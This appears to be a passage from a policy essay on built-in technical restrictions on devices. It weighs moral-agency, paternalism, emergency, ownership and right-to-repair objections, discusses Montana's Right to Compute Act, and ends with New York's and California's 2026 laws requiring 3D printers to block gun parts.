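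Jorgensen (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, denies that autonomy requires a right to do wrong. Jorgensen thinks the intuition that people have this right comes from caution, because wrongly interfering and wrongly holding back carry different risks. If that is correct, the case for leaving people alone is strongest when we are unsure whether they are doing wrong. A device applies its rule in advance, whatever the circumstances. Caution is therefore a strong reason not to build in a disputed rule, but a much weaker reason not to stop someone who tries to drive at three times the alcohol limit.

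### The moral-agency objection

Another objection to built-in restrictions concerns people who would never have broken the rule. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who could break a law but don't are choosing to obey it.
2. A restriction that makes the breach impossible ends that choice, for honest people as well as offenders.
3. Having the choice is valuable, or is something that people are owed, even when the law is a good one.
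4. The restriction therefore costs everyone something, and the state needs a reason for imposing that cost even if the device never makes a mistake.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Burk and Gillespie (2006), in *Autonomy and Morality in DRM and Anti-Circumvention Law*, defend that step as a matter of respect. They write about digital rights management, the copy protection on music and films, and the laws against removing it.

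Burk and Gillespie draw on the philosopher Herbert Morris, who distinguished two ways for the state to respond to harmful conduct. Criminal law treats offenders as responsible for their choices, which makes punishment what Burk and Gillespie call "a backhanded compliment". A medical approach treats them as unable to choose properly, which spares them blame but lets someone else make decisions for them. Burk and Gillespie argue that state-backed copy protection treats ordinary users in the second way, like children whose parents have locked up the cookie jar. Users can ask the copyright owner for permission, but having to ask confirms that they are in a child's position.

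Burk and Gillespie also think that the law loses support when people cannot break it, because obeying it no longer shows consent. Someone who could steal a chocolate bar but leaves it on the shelf accepts the law in a small way, and can see other shoppers doing the same. They think these choices help to make the law legitimate, even for people who feel they had little say in writing it.

Kerr (2010), in *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, focuses more on moral development. People need practical wisdom to become virtuous, and Kerr argues that widespread digital locks would weaken both their ability and their desire to cultivate it. This prediction assumes that a state supports locks everywhere, so it gives little reason to oppose any single lock.

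The legal scholar Roger Brownsword applies a similar concern to communities. In Brownsword's view, members of a moral community try to do the right thing for the right reason, and this effort is meaningful only if they can also do wrong. *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling*, which cites Brownsword's work, gives the example of a golf cart that stops when someone tries to drive it out of bounds. Members of a club with such carts would all keep to the course, but nobody could tell which of them did so out of consideration.

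Restrictions can also make people less careful. Rich points out that people who don't want to break a law normally avoid coming close to breaking it, in case they do so by accident. If they know a device will stop them, they can go right up to the limit. An attempt that the device blocks is then weak evidence that they meant to do wrong.

### How much choice a block removes

Locked doors are an obvious problem for the moral-agency objection. A lock gives the neighbours no chance to show that they would stay out of an unlocked house, yet hardly anyone thinks that it insults them. Burk and Gillespie reply partly that the law excuses people who break a lock in desperate need. They also argue that information differs from other property, because people need books, music and films to develop as individuals and take part in public life. This reply considerably narrows the objection, which still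 applies to a filter on what people can read but gives little support to someone who objects to an ignition interlock.

Jorgensen replies more broadly that people can make morally significant choices, and develop their characters, entirely among permitted acts, as long as some of those acts are morally better than others. Someone whose scanner won't copy banknotes still has to decide how much to give away and how patiently to treat a difficult relative. Blocking a single crime removes very few such choices. The loss would be greater if devices took over many everyday decisions, which is what worries Kerr.

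A restriction may not affect the choices of people who obey for their own reasons. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a person who decides to do something, unaware that an observer would have forced them to do it if they had wavered. He concluded that the person is responsible for the act even though they could not have avoided it. Similarly, someone who never considers forging money is acting on their own values, whether or not their scanner would have stopped them. The comparison is weaker for someone who knows about the block and obeys only because disobedience would fail.

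Another problem with the objection is that this freedom can harm other people. Even if a drinker's freedom to choose a taxi has moral value, the drinker endangers pedestrians by choosing the car. The state can treat people as responsible adults without making strangers' lives depend on their decisions. This reply seems decisive for grave harm to others, but it is much weaker for minor offences or for rules about what people may read and say.

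### From blocking a motive to blocking a device

Philosophers have had a more extreme version of this argument over moral enhancement, the use of drugs or technology to make people behave better. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris borrowed a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand but "free to fall". Harris argued that if a treatment made it impossible to do wrong, doing right would no longer be a choice and would have no virtue.

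In 2012, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson described a thought experiment called the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone forms an intention to commit murder or another grave wrong, the machine changes the intention, and the person loses the wish to do it. It ignores lesser wrongs such as small lies. Savulescu and Persson argue that people who decide against murder by themselves remain as free as before. They accept that people whose intentions the machine changes lose some freedom, but argue that freedom is only one value and that preventing murder can be worth the loss.

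Much of Harris's concern does not apply to a device that blocks an action but leaves the motive alone. A forger whose scanner refuses banknotes can still want to forge, decide to do it and try. The forger also notices the obstacle and can resent or campaign against it, whereas a person whose mind the God Machine had changed would not know that anything had happened.

Part of the concern carries over, because a choice is worth less if nobody can act on it. A block on scanners leaves the forger free to look for another tool. If every tool blocked forgery, the forger could still decide to forge but could do little to act on that decision.

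Savulescu and Persson's God Machine prevents only grave wrongs, and that limit also suits real devices. A government that built in only the most serious prohibitions would leave most moral choices to individuals. But a defender of real devices can't assume they are as accurate as the God Machine. The machine reads intentions, so it never stops an innocent person, whereas a scanner can stop the teacher with the poster.

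### Protecting users from themselves

Burk and Gillespie's comparison with the cookie jar fits best when a restriction exists for the user's own good. Rich, following the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, defines paternalism as interference with someone against their will on the ground that it will benefit or protect them. A drunk-driving interlock often saves the driver's life, but it isn't paternalistic, because its main purpose is to protect other people.

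Some anti-crime measures restrict the potential victim. Rich imagines a law that makes email providers block any message containing a Social Security number, so that fraudsters can't trick people into sending theirs. Rich argues that such a law needs more justification than a similar restriction on the fraudster, because the victim bears less blame for the crime. The law would also stop someone from knowingly sending the number to their accountant.

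The seat belt ignition interlock shows how strongly people can react to such a restriction. US regulators introduced it for 1974 model-year cars, which would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. No state required adults to wear seat belts until New York did in 1984. The interlock therefore stopped people from doing something lawful, mainly for their own protection.

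It also required people to act, and Rich notes that compelling an action generally intrudes on autonomy more than preventing one. For the same reason, a sensor that measures alcohol without the driver's help is less intrusive than a tube the driver has to blow into before every trip.

Members of the public complained of "Big Brotherism". Congress ended the requirement in 1974 and also barred any requirement for a warning buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. The repeal is good evidence that the public would not accept the device, but weaker evidence that it violated anyone's rights, since voters can also reject justified measures, and seat belts save lives.

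States later passed seat belt laws that people could still break, but Rich predicts that a device to enforce them would meet at least as much resistance as red-light cameras have. People seem more willing to accept a rule about their own safety when they can still decide whether to obey it.

A defender of the interlock can reply that unbelted people also harm others, since they can injure fellow passengers in a crash and the public may pay for their treatment. But almost any risky activity burdens other people in some way. If every such burden were enough to justify a restriction, a government could use devices to control what people eat or which sports they play. The harm to others should be serious enough to justify the restriction by itself.

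Another defence is that many drivers want to wear a belt but forget. That may well be true, but a reminder or an interlock they could switch off would help them just as much. The defence supports a default that the user can change, but gives no reason to force an interlock on someone who has thought about it and refused.

Children are a different case, because a good parent treats a small child in roughly the way that would insult a competent adult. A phone that blocks nude images for a ten-year-old doesn't override the judgement of a competent adult user, but it may override the judgement of the child's parents. Rich notes that a restriction on what minors can post online would interfere with parents' decisions, which the US Constitution may protect. Giving parents control of the setting would meet this objection, although a 17-year-old has a much stronger claim than a ten-year-old to decide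 for themselves.

### Emergencies

People sometimes need to break even good laws. Rich gives the examples of a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters an embargoed port to escape a storm. Prosecutors usually don't charge such people, or a court accepts the defence of necessity, which covers people who break a law to prevent a greater harm. Both responses come after the law has been broken, so they don't help a driver whose car is built to prevent speeding.

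Thomson's case of the locked medicine box shows that a life can depend on being able to break a rule. The rescuers can save a child only because they can break the box open. If the lock were perfect, the child would die, even though the rescuers would be just as justified in trying to open it.

Burk and Gillespie use the example of self-defence, an exception to the law against murder that courts apply after hearing the facts. A device that prevented all killing would leave no room for that exception. Such a device would also stop the attacker, so losing the exception would matter less. But if attackers can get round a block and the people defending themselves cannot, losing the exception could lead to deaths.

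A designer can respond by adding an exception or an override. Rich considers a husband who is over the alcohol limit when his wife goes into labour and nobody else can drive her to hospital. An override would help this couple, but drunk people are bad judges of what counts as an emergency, and many would probably use it to drive home from a bar. If the car alerted the police each time someone used the override, officers would have to check every claim. A sober driver whom the sensor had misread might then face a long and unpleasant roadside stop.

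Rich adds that an interlock without exceptions could make people drink less when they might have to drive, and regards none of these arguments as conclusive. The case for an emergency override depends on how often real emergencies occur, what happens to people whom the device blocks in one, and how much harm misuse of the override would allow. A scanner that refuses to copy banknotes can probably do without an override, because it is hard to imagine an emergency that requires a forged banknote. The case is much stronger for a speed limiter, because urgent journeys to hospital are foreseeable.

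People must also be able to use the exception in practice. Burk and Gillespie report that US law lets some people bypass copy protection, including libraries deciding what to acquire and parents checking what a web filter blocks. But the law bans almost all distribution of the tools they would need, so most of them cannot use their exemption. Similarly, a right to apply for permission would not help a driver with an injured passenger if the answer took a week.

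### Protest and laws that stop changing

People also break laws to change them. Opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards, and civil-rights activists held sit-ins that the authorities treated as trespass. Rich notes that the illegality of such acts can be an essential part of their message. These protesters often act openly and accept the punishment, hoping this will make other people reconsider the law.

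Burk and Gillespie describe a small-scale equivalent in copyright, where some hackers who broke copy protection called it "electronic civil disobedience". Burk and Gillespie don't consider this equal to the struggle for civil rights, but they argue that both use the same tactic, which would be impossible if nobody could remove the restriction.

People can usually still protest in other ways. A device that blocks forgery doesn't stop them from marching or writing to a newspaper about the currency laws. Someone who objects to the restriction itself can remove it in public and accept the consequences, if the design allows it. An override that records who used it would suit such protesters, because they want to be seen. The objection is therefore strongest against a restriction that enforces a contested law and that nobody can openly defy.

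Courts may also need somebody to break a law before they can judge it. Rich gives three American examples. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after the state convicted Mildred and Richard Loving of breaking it. It struck down Texas's ban on flag burning after the state convicted a man under it, and Texas's ban on gay sex after two men challenged their convictions. If a device had made these acts impossible, there would have been no convictions to appeal.

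Useful technology can depend on similar tests. When people began recording television at home, nobody knew whether it was lawful. The Supreme Court could settle the question in *Sony* only because the company had already sold a machine that could record broadcasts. If Congress had required manufacturers to make recorders that could not record broadcasts, millions of people would have lost a lawful use and never learned that it was lawful.

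*Assessing Digital Preemption* (Rosenthal, 2011) develops objections to laws that work through digital design. Rich reports that one of them is "stasis", the danger that the law stops evolving. Prosecutions and trials take place in public, Rich explains, so people can see a law at work and object to it. When a device removes an option instead, the people affected may not notice that anything is missing, or may not realise that the government is responsible. Legislators may then hear few complaints, even if most people no longer agree with the law.

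But a visible restriction that annoys most people may bring reform sooner than ordinary enforcement would, as the history of the seat-belt interlock suggests. Congress acted against the interlock little more than a year after the first cars with it went on sale, because drivers dealt with it every day and knew whom to blame. A criminal law that the police rarely enforce, by contrast, can survive for decades because it troubles so few people.

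Stasis is more dangerous when a restriction is hard to notice, or when it affects a minority with little political influence. The Lovings and the men in the Texas case needed the courts because most legislators had no reason to fear their votes. A built-in restriction could have left them without help from either the courts or the legislature.

The legal scholar Timo Rademacher asked in the subtitle of a 2020 article, "Do We Need a Right to Violate the Law?" A general right to do so would be hard to defend, since it would protect murderers as well as protesters. Test cases support a narrower demand, that people should be able to challenge a restriction without first breaking the law behind it. A government could let any owner of a device sue over the mandate, clearly label the restriction as the government's own, and make the mandate expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it.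 These measures would answer much of the stasis objection, but they would not help a driver in an emergency.

### Questions to ask of a proposal

An assessor can ask the people proposing a restriction the following questions. No single answer in the right-hand column is enough to reject the restriction, but each one adds to what the proposers have to justify.

| Question | Answers that count against the restriction |
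|---|---|
| Does the forbidden act violate other people's rights or put them in serious danger? | People mainly find it offensive or immoral, or it is an early step that seldom leads to harm. |
| Does the act belong to speech, belief, private life or another area of personal choice? | It does, and a mandate would make every available device refuse it. |
| Would the public still support the law if everyone had to obey it all the time? | Support depends on the police ignoring most violations. |
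| Whom does the restriction protect? | It mainly protects the competent adults it stops, and a reminder or an optional setting would help those who want help. |
| What does it require of people who have done nothing wrong? | They have to perform some action, such as a breath test, every time they use the device. |
| Could a reasonable person need to break the rule in an emergency? | Such emergencies are foreseeable, and no exception would work in the time available. |
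| How would people who think the law unjust challenge it? | The restriction is hard to notice or affects mostly a minority, and courts will hear only people whom the state has prosecuted. |
| How many everyday decisions do other devices already make for the same people? | The proposal is part of a wide programme that would leave them few chances to use their own judgement. |

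## Ownership and control of the device

Many owners object to a built-in restriction because they paid for the device and think they should decide what it does. The strength of this objection depends on which rights a buyer gets in a sale, because ownership combines several rights and a restriction may remove only one.

### The parts of ownership

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré divided full ownership into eleven parts in his essay *Ownership* (1961). An owner can possess a thing and keep others away from it, use it, decide who else uses it and how, and sell it or give it away. These rights have no end date, and nobody may simply take the thing. Honoré also listed a duty not to use it harmfully. Someone can be an owner without having every part. A landlord still owns a flat while a tenant has the sole right to live in it.

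A restricted device therefore still belongs to its buyer, but the buyer has less than full ownership. What is missing depends on the restriction.

| Part of ownership | What it normally allows | A restriction that takes some of it away |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Using the thing for any lawful purpose | A scanner refuses an enlarged banknote that a teacher wants for a poster. |
| Management | Changing how the thing works, or paying someone else to | Secure boot rejects system software that the owner has chosen. |
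| Exclusion | Keeping outsiders from controlling the thing | The maker switches off a function over the internet. |
| Transfer | Selling the thing with everything that came with it | A feature stops working when the device changes hands. |
| No end date | Using the thing until it wears out | A chip stops when its operating licence expires. |

Some companies already make remote changes to products they have sold, for commercial reasons. Van Daalen reports in *The Right to Root* (2023) that Tesla has remotely disabled features of cars that changed owners. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' e-readers because of a copyright claim.

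Losing the ability to manage the device is often the most serious loss, because the lock that protects a block on a narrow set of uses can also stop the owner from paying someone to fix a fault that the maker ignores.

Buyers usually own a device's hardware but have only a licence to use the software that runs it. Since most of what a modern device does depends on that software, the licence terms can remove much of the control buyers seemed to gain by buying it.

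### The free-software objection

The programmer Richard Stallman started the free software movement, which holds the least compromising version of the ownership objection. Van Daalen traces the movement to a printer that kept jamming at MIT in the 1970s. Stallman wanted to fix the problem but had the printer's software only in compiled form, which people can't easily read or change. He concluded that people should be free to run, study, change and share the software they use. "Freedom means having control over your own life," he later wrote, and argued that people who depend on a program need control over it too.

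The movement's definition of free software begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In a 2012 essay, *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them*, Stallman compares a program to a pen. He argues that toolmakers should not police what people do with their tools, even when someone uses a pen for something as wrong as writing an order to torture a prisoner.

Locked hardware can take away this freedom even when the software is free. *On technical restrictions and social justice*, by Free Software Foundation Latin America (FSFLA), describes digital video recorders that ran free software but used hardware to stop owners from running modified versions. It calls this practice "Tivoization", after the company TiVo.

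The Free Software Foundation responded in 2007 with a new version of its General Public License. A company that sells a consumer product containing software under this licence must give buyers what they need to install their own versions, including any keys. The rule doesn't apply to products whose software not even the company can change. This exception suggests that the foundation is less worried about missing functions than about devices that the maker can change but the owner can't.

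FSFLA also argues that a company that enforces the law through software becomes a "private lawmaker". The law is often unclear at its edges, and a programmer who has to draw a precise line may forbid things that a court would allow. A government mandate partly answers this complaint, because a legislature has then made the rule. But the company still has to translate the rule into code, and the owner is bound by its interpretation.

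Control over a device also has practical value. MIT Technology Review's *You Bought It. Who Controls It?* (2003) quotes the computer scientist Edward Felten, who defines the "freedom to tinker" as the freedom to understand, discuss, repair and modify the devices you own. The article describes farmers who raised the axle of a Ford Model T, took off a wheel and used the hub to drive their machinery, which they could do without Ford foreseeing or approving it.

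In *Who is your hard drive working for?*, a post on Oxford's Uehiro blog, the philosopher Anders Sandberg objects to devices that serve someone other than their owner. Western Digital had sold networked hard drives that stopped customers from sharing most common types of media file, regardless of who owned the copyright, so people couldn't share even their own home videos. Sandberg calls such devices "disloyal" and argues that a maker who controls them interferes indirectly with the owner's rights to control their use and to exclude outsiders.

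These objections are most persuasive for a device whose use mainly affects its owner. They are weaker for a car, because the people it might hit have not chosen its software. Van Daalen cites Doctorow's example of an owner who reprograms a self-driving car to ignore speed limits. Stallman's argument from control over one's own life does little to justify this reprogramming, because it also puts other people's lives at risk.

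### Ownership and harm to others

Defenders of restrictions can reply that ownership, as Honoré describes it, includes a duty not to use property harmfully. Even Nozick, who gave property rights great weight, wrote that owning a knife lets you leave it where you like, but not in someone's chest. If owning a scanner never included a right to forge money, a scanner that prevents forgery takes nothing from its owner.

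Sandberg accepts a version of this reply. According to the Uehiro blog post, safeguards against endangering others would be "completely acceptable" from the standpoint of property rights. One example is a car that prevents a drunk or sleepy person from driving.

The reply is sound in the forger's case, but Sandberg's conclusion is too broad. An owner's duty not to cause harm doesn't give anyone else a right to control their property in advance. You have a duty not to run over pedestrians, for example, but that doesn't entitle your neighbours to keep your car keys. The reply also doesn't cover harmless uses, such as the teacher's poster.

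Sandberg recognises part of this problem and warns that devices lack judgement, for instance in an emergency. Sandberg prefers designs that leave the decision to the owner, such as a gun that reports to the police when, where and at what its owner fires it. The owner keeps control but loses some privacy.

### Conditions that follow goods after a sale

Courts have long resisted sellers who try to control goods after selling them. The US Supreme Court applied this tradition to patents in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017).

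Lexmark sold toner cartridges for its printers at full price without conditions, or at roughly 20% off to customers who agreed to use the cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. A microchip in the discounted cartridges prevented reuse. Other companies bought empty cartridges from Lexmark's customers, got around the chip, refilled the cartridges and sold them. Lexmark sued one of these companies, Impression Products, for infringing its patents.

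The Court ruled against Lexmark, holding that a patent owner who sells a product gives up all patent rights in that item, whatever conditions it attaches to the sale. Part of its reasoning was that such conditions would burden trade. A garage can repair and resell used cars because it doesn't have to worry that a parts maker will sue. If every patent holder could keep control after the sale, the garage would have to investigate thousands of parts.

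The ruling gives owners only limited support. The Court left open whether Lexmark could enforce its contracts against the customers who had signed them, and it did not require Lexmark to remove the chip. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, but a built-in restriction such as the chip also affects later owners, so it can impose limits that the Court would not let Lexmark impose through patent law.

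### The ban on breaking digital locks

An owner who tries to remove a restriction may violate section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998. It bans getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and most trade in tools for doing so. Congress was thinking mainly of films and music, but the software in a printer or car is a copyrighted work too, so companies have argued that the ban also covers locks on ordinary devices.

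Lexmark made this argument before its patent case, when it sued Static Control, whose chips let refilled cartridges work in Lexmark printers. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2004, partly because anyone who bought the printer could already read its software without breaking the lock. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether breaking a lock can violate section 1201 if it leads to no copyright infringement, so an owner who removes a restriction for a lawful purpose may still face legal risk.

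Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for particular uses. Existing exemptions cover some phone jailbreaking (removing the maker's limits on software), security research and the repair of many devices. In 2024 the Librarian added the repair of commercial food equipment, such as ice-cream machines. One exemption lets people use unapproved materials in a 3D printer, but it doesn't cover removing a filter on what the printer can make.

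These exemptions generally don't cover the sale of unlocking tools, so many owners face the same problem that Burk and Gillespie found with the exemptions for libraries and parents.

European Union law takes a different approach. Van Daalen explains that it generally bans circumvention but requires member states to ensure that rights holders, in certain circumstances, give users a way to benefit from copyright exceptions. How much this helps users depends on national law, and it remains uncertain whether jailbreaking tools are lawful.

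### A right to root

Some critics want owners to have "root", or full administrative control of their devices. Van Daalen asks whether European human rights law could support a right to root. He bases the argument mainly on privacy, because contracts can limit property rights and it is unclear how far states must prevent this. Freedom of expression applies more clearly to a phone than to a thermostat.

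Van Daalen's argument starts with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it to cover personal autonomy as well as freedom from unwanted attention. Van Daalen argues that root access serves both, because it lets people use their devices to develop their own lives and lets them remove software through which others watch or control them.

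European law also treats personal devices as part of private life. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court reviewed a law that let the state search computers remotely, and recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information systems. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that information stored on a user's device belongs to their private sphere, whether or not it is personal data.

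Human rights law is difficult to apply to manufacturers because it mainly limits what states do, while private companies impose most device restrictions. Van Daalen therefore relies on cases in which the European Court held that states must protect people's private information from unauthorised access by others. But the Court didn't hold in those cases that states must give people root access to their devices, and governments could meet this duty with other security measures.

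Van Daalen concludes that human rights law can support a right to root, and that laws that ban rooting interfere with privacy. The right might protect people from liability for unlocking their own devices, but courts would have to weigh it against traffic safety, health, security and copyright. He also distinguishes a device with one user from a shared system, where root access could let one person read another's files or spend another's money.

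The privacy argument seems weaker against a restriction that works offline and collects no data. A banknote detector of that kind limits what a person can do, but it doesn't let outsiders watch them. However, a government mandate makes the argument easier in one respect, because the state itself would be interfering and an owner would not first have to show that the state had a duty to control private companies.

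Other scholars have proposed different remedies. According to van Daalen, Joshua Fairfield's "right to hack" would let owners repair and modify their devices and stop forced updates, and would bar makers from using updates to remove root access. Ido Kilovaty proposes letting owners modify devices to fix security flaws. Paul Ohm and Nathaniel Kim propose a switch that turns off a product's "smart" functions. An owner could use it to stop a refrigerator from sending data to its maker, but not to install new software.

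### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects computer owners from some restrictions by their state government. If a government restriction on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes infringes rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

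The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means can't achieve. Its examples include preventing fraud and protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. The test resembles the proportionality test but is stricter about aims, because a merely legitimate aim is not enough.

The Act's definition of computational resources covers hardware, software, sensors and almost anything else that processes information. A state law requiring 3D printers to refuse gun parts would therefore probably come under the Act if it also stopped lawful printing, and the state would have to show that no milder measure would work. If a filter could stop only unlawful prints, the Act would not help the owner, because it protects only lawful purposes.

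The Act doesn't apply to private companies or the federal government, and it leaves intellectual property law unchanged. It therefore gives Montana residents no right to break a manufacturer's lock and no defence under section 1201. Its sponsors also didn't oppose every built-in control. The bill's earlier title called for "shutdown capabilities" in critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The final version replaced these with a risk management policy.

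Barkley and Chinault defend such laws in *right to compute explained*, written for the Abundance Institute, a policy group that supports them. They say that a right to compute "is not a right to break the law" and that governments should regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity. On that view, a use restriction aimed precisely at a crime is easier to defend than a capability restriction, although either would have to pass the test.

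Critics object mainly to the burden these laws put on local governments. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted five right-to-compute proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most followed a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, and most would set a very high legal standard for local rules on AI.

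New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. The state's House passed a bill on 11 March 2026 after its committee supported it by 15 votes to 0, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). On 14 May the Senate sent the bill to interim study, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. The House had already rejected a proposed constitutional amendment on the same subject. *In policy shift, Republicans say they'll pursue a moratorium* (Matherly, 2026) reports that by September, Republicans in the state were planning to pursue a moratorium on AI data centres.

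An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The full House had not passed it by August. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was still in a House committee in March 2026.

Arizona has adopted a narrower rule. *HB 2342*, which the governor signed in 2025, stops cities and counties from restricting lawful computing in people's homes. But in 2026 the governor vetoed *HB 2592*, which would have limited state agencies' power to make rules specifically about AI or computational resources.

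### When a purchase counts as consent

A defender of a restriction can also argue that buyers accepted it. Sandberg largely agrees when both sides freely made the bargain, even if the controls are excessive. In the Western Digital case, buyers had not freely agreed to the block. The box did not mention it, and the company's website advertised that customers could "Share Photos and Files", mentioning the limit only in a footnote added later.

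Even a buyer who has the information may not use it well. FSFLA describes companies that sell locked equipment below cost and recover the loss through expensive services. It argues that customers often don't notice the trap, and seldom connect their later frustration with the original purchase. That is a good reason to require clear notice of the lock and its likely cost, but it doesn't rule out reasonably choosing a restricted product. Some of Lexmark's customers, for example, may have been happy to give up refilling a cartridge in return for a discount.

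Buyers consent only to what they could understand at the time of purchase. Someone who knowingly buys a scanner that won't scan banknotes has not agreed to a later change that stops it scanning maps. A licence may allow the maker to change the software, but such a general clause is weak evidence that the buyer accepted a particular new restriction. The buyer also cannot consent for someone who later gets the device second-hand.

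Someone who rents a device has a weaker complaint about limits on it than an owner does. A car hire company, for example, still owns and manages the car, so it can limit the speed if it tells the customer. A buyer whose new device lacks a function also has a weaker complaint than an owner whose device loses that function later. The buyer never had the function, and makers do not have to include every possible one.

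But a missing function differs from one that the maker has installed and locked. Van Daalen reports that BMW and Audi announced options, such as heated seats, that they could switch on over the internet. Drivers can fit seat heaters in a car that has none, but if the heaters are installed and locked, drivers need the maker's permission or must defeat the lock to use parts they already have. The lock limits drivers' control over a car they own, even if the contract clearly said that heating would cost extra.

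Buyers mostly can't consent to a restriction in a meaningful way when every maker must impose it. David Hume made a similar point about political consent in 1748. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying, since the alternative is to jump into the sea. Going without a 3D printer is much less drastic, so a hobbyist who buys a restricted one has made some choice. It is harder to say this of someone who needs a phone to work or to use a bank. *Access to Generative AI* (Reslan, Malfacini and Chen, 2026) argues that access to a technology often goes from being a privilege to a right once people can't take a meaningful part in society without it.

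US Senator Fritz Hollings proposed a bill that would have required all electronic devices, from computers to Furby toys, to contain software limiting their owners' ability to inspect and modify them, according to MIT Technology Review. The bill never became law. If it had, competition could not have given buyers an unrestricted device, because no company could have legally sold one, although some experts thought competition would still protect users.

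Companies can produce much the same result without a mandate. If every phone maker adopts the same lock, buyers cannot get an unrestricted phone. An assessor should therefore check what people can buy and at what price, as well as whether the law requires the restriction.

### One printer in three situations

Suppose a plumber buys a 3D printer to make replacement fittings. The printer compares each design with a library of gun parts and blocks close matches, which include a few of the plumber's tubes.

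If the box clearly describes the filter, and another company sells a similar printer without one, the plumber has little reason to complain. The purchase is good evidence that the plumber accepted the loss of those few uses, perhaps for a lower price. If the maker also blocks repairs or other software without disclosing it, that still needs a separate justification. If the plumber sells the printer, the next owner should get the same warning, because the plumber's consent doesn't pass to them.

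The plumber has a much stronger complaint if the printer was sold without a filter and the maker adds one in a later update, because the printer then does less than the plumber paid for. Van Daalen describes a comparable case, in which HP installed a "security update" that began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges five months later. The delay would have made it hard for owners to connect the loss with the update.

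Letting the plumber refuse the filter would solve the problem only if the printer kept working and still received security fixes. If the danger is too serious to leave the choice to owners, the maker should treat the change more like a product recall and offer a refund or a replacement that can do the work the printer no longer can. The plumber did nothing wrong, and should not have to bear the whole loss under Thomson's view of justified infringement.

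If a law requires every maker to include the filter, disclosure no longer does much to justify the filter, because the plumber can't buy an unrestricted printer. The government then has to show that preventing illegal gun-making is worth the lawful uses that everyone loses. A Montana law of this kind would probably have to pass the Right to Compute Act's test, but a federal law would not.

A claim for compensation under the US Constitution would probably fail. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including those acquired before the ban. It treated ownership as a bundle of rights and held that destroying one of those rights was not a taking of property, since the owners could still keep the objects or give them away. A court could apply the same reasoning to a restricted printer that can still make almost everything.

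The moral claim is stronger than the constitutional one. A legislature could apply the mandate only to new printers, leaving existing owners with what they bought. It could also let people whose work needs the blocked shapes buy an unrestricted model, or subsidize buying the fittings elsewhere. If it instead ordered makers to add the filter to existing printers through an update, the plumber would lose a function already paid for and could not buy an unrestricted replacement.

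## Lawful uses blocked by mistake

Two US states now plan to require something close to the plumber's filtered printer. New York in May 2026 and California in September 2026 enacted laws that could ban the sale of 3D printers unless they block the printing of gun parts. Both laws are impossibility structures in Rich's sense. They are also a good test of how much lawful users can lose to false blocks, because gun parts are a very small share of what people print.

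### What New York and California require

Under New York's law, a printer must not start any job until an algorithm has checked the design file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) lists the illegal parts as an unfinished frame or receiver (the body that holds a gun's working parts), any major component of a firearm, and any part "designed and intended" for turning a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law covers machines that cut material away as well as those that build it up, so it applies to a computer-controlled mill in a metal workshop.

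A state agency may create a library of files for guns and illegal parts, including scans of guns that police have seized. It can share the library with printer makers, software vendors and other experts who develop detectors, but it must forbid them to publish the contents.

According to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), nobody may sell or deliver a printer in the state without the blocking technology, and the attorney general can sue anyone who does. Gun companies that break the rule also face a civil penalty of $5,000 per product. Only buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence are exempt, and they need the attorney general's written authorisation before each purchase.

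California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The final text (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026) covers firearms and devices that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. It doesn't create a state library or specify what the algorithm should compare files with. It protects people from one kind of civil lawsuit if they share gun files solely to develop and test blocking technology, or to maintain a library for that purpose. The act exempts printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, and the state's Department of Justice can add other exceptions.

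Neither state's printer rules punish an owner for disabling the check. Earlier versions of the California bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), would have made it a crime to do so with intent to manufacture firearms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that this would effectively criminalise independent open-source software for printers, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The legislature dropped the offence before passing the bill. A plumber who disables the check to print a fitting would break neither printer law, although section 1201 could still create some legal risk. Printing guns illegally is a separate crime in both states.

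Owners of older 3D printers may lose the right to sell them unless regulators add an exception. *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that existing machines will be exempt, and their owners can indeed keep using them. But once the California ban starts, it will cover the sale of any printer without the block, and the text makes no exception for old ones. New York's wording is just as broad.

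### Laws that wait for a working detector

Legislators in both states made the duty depend on a later finding that the technology is feasible.

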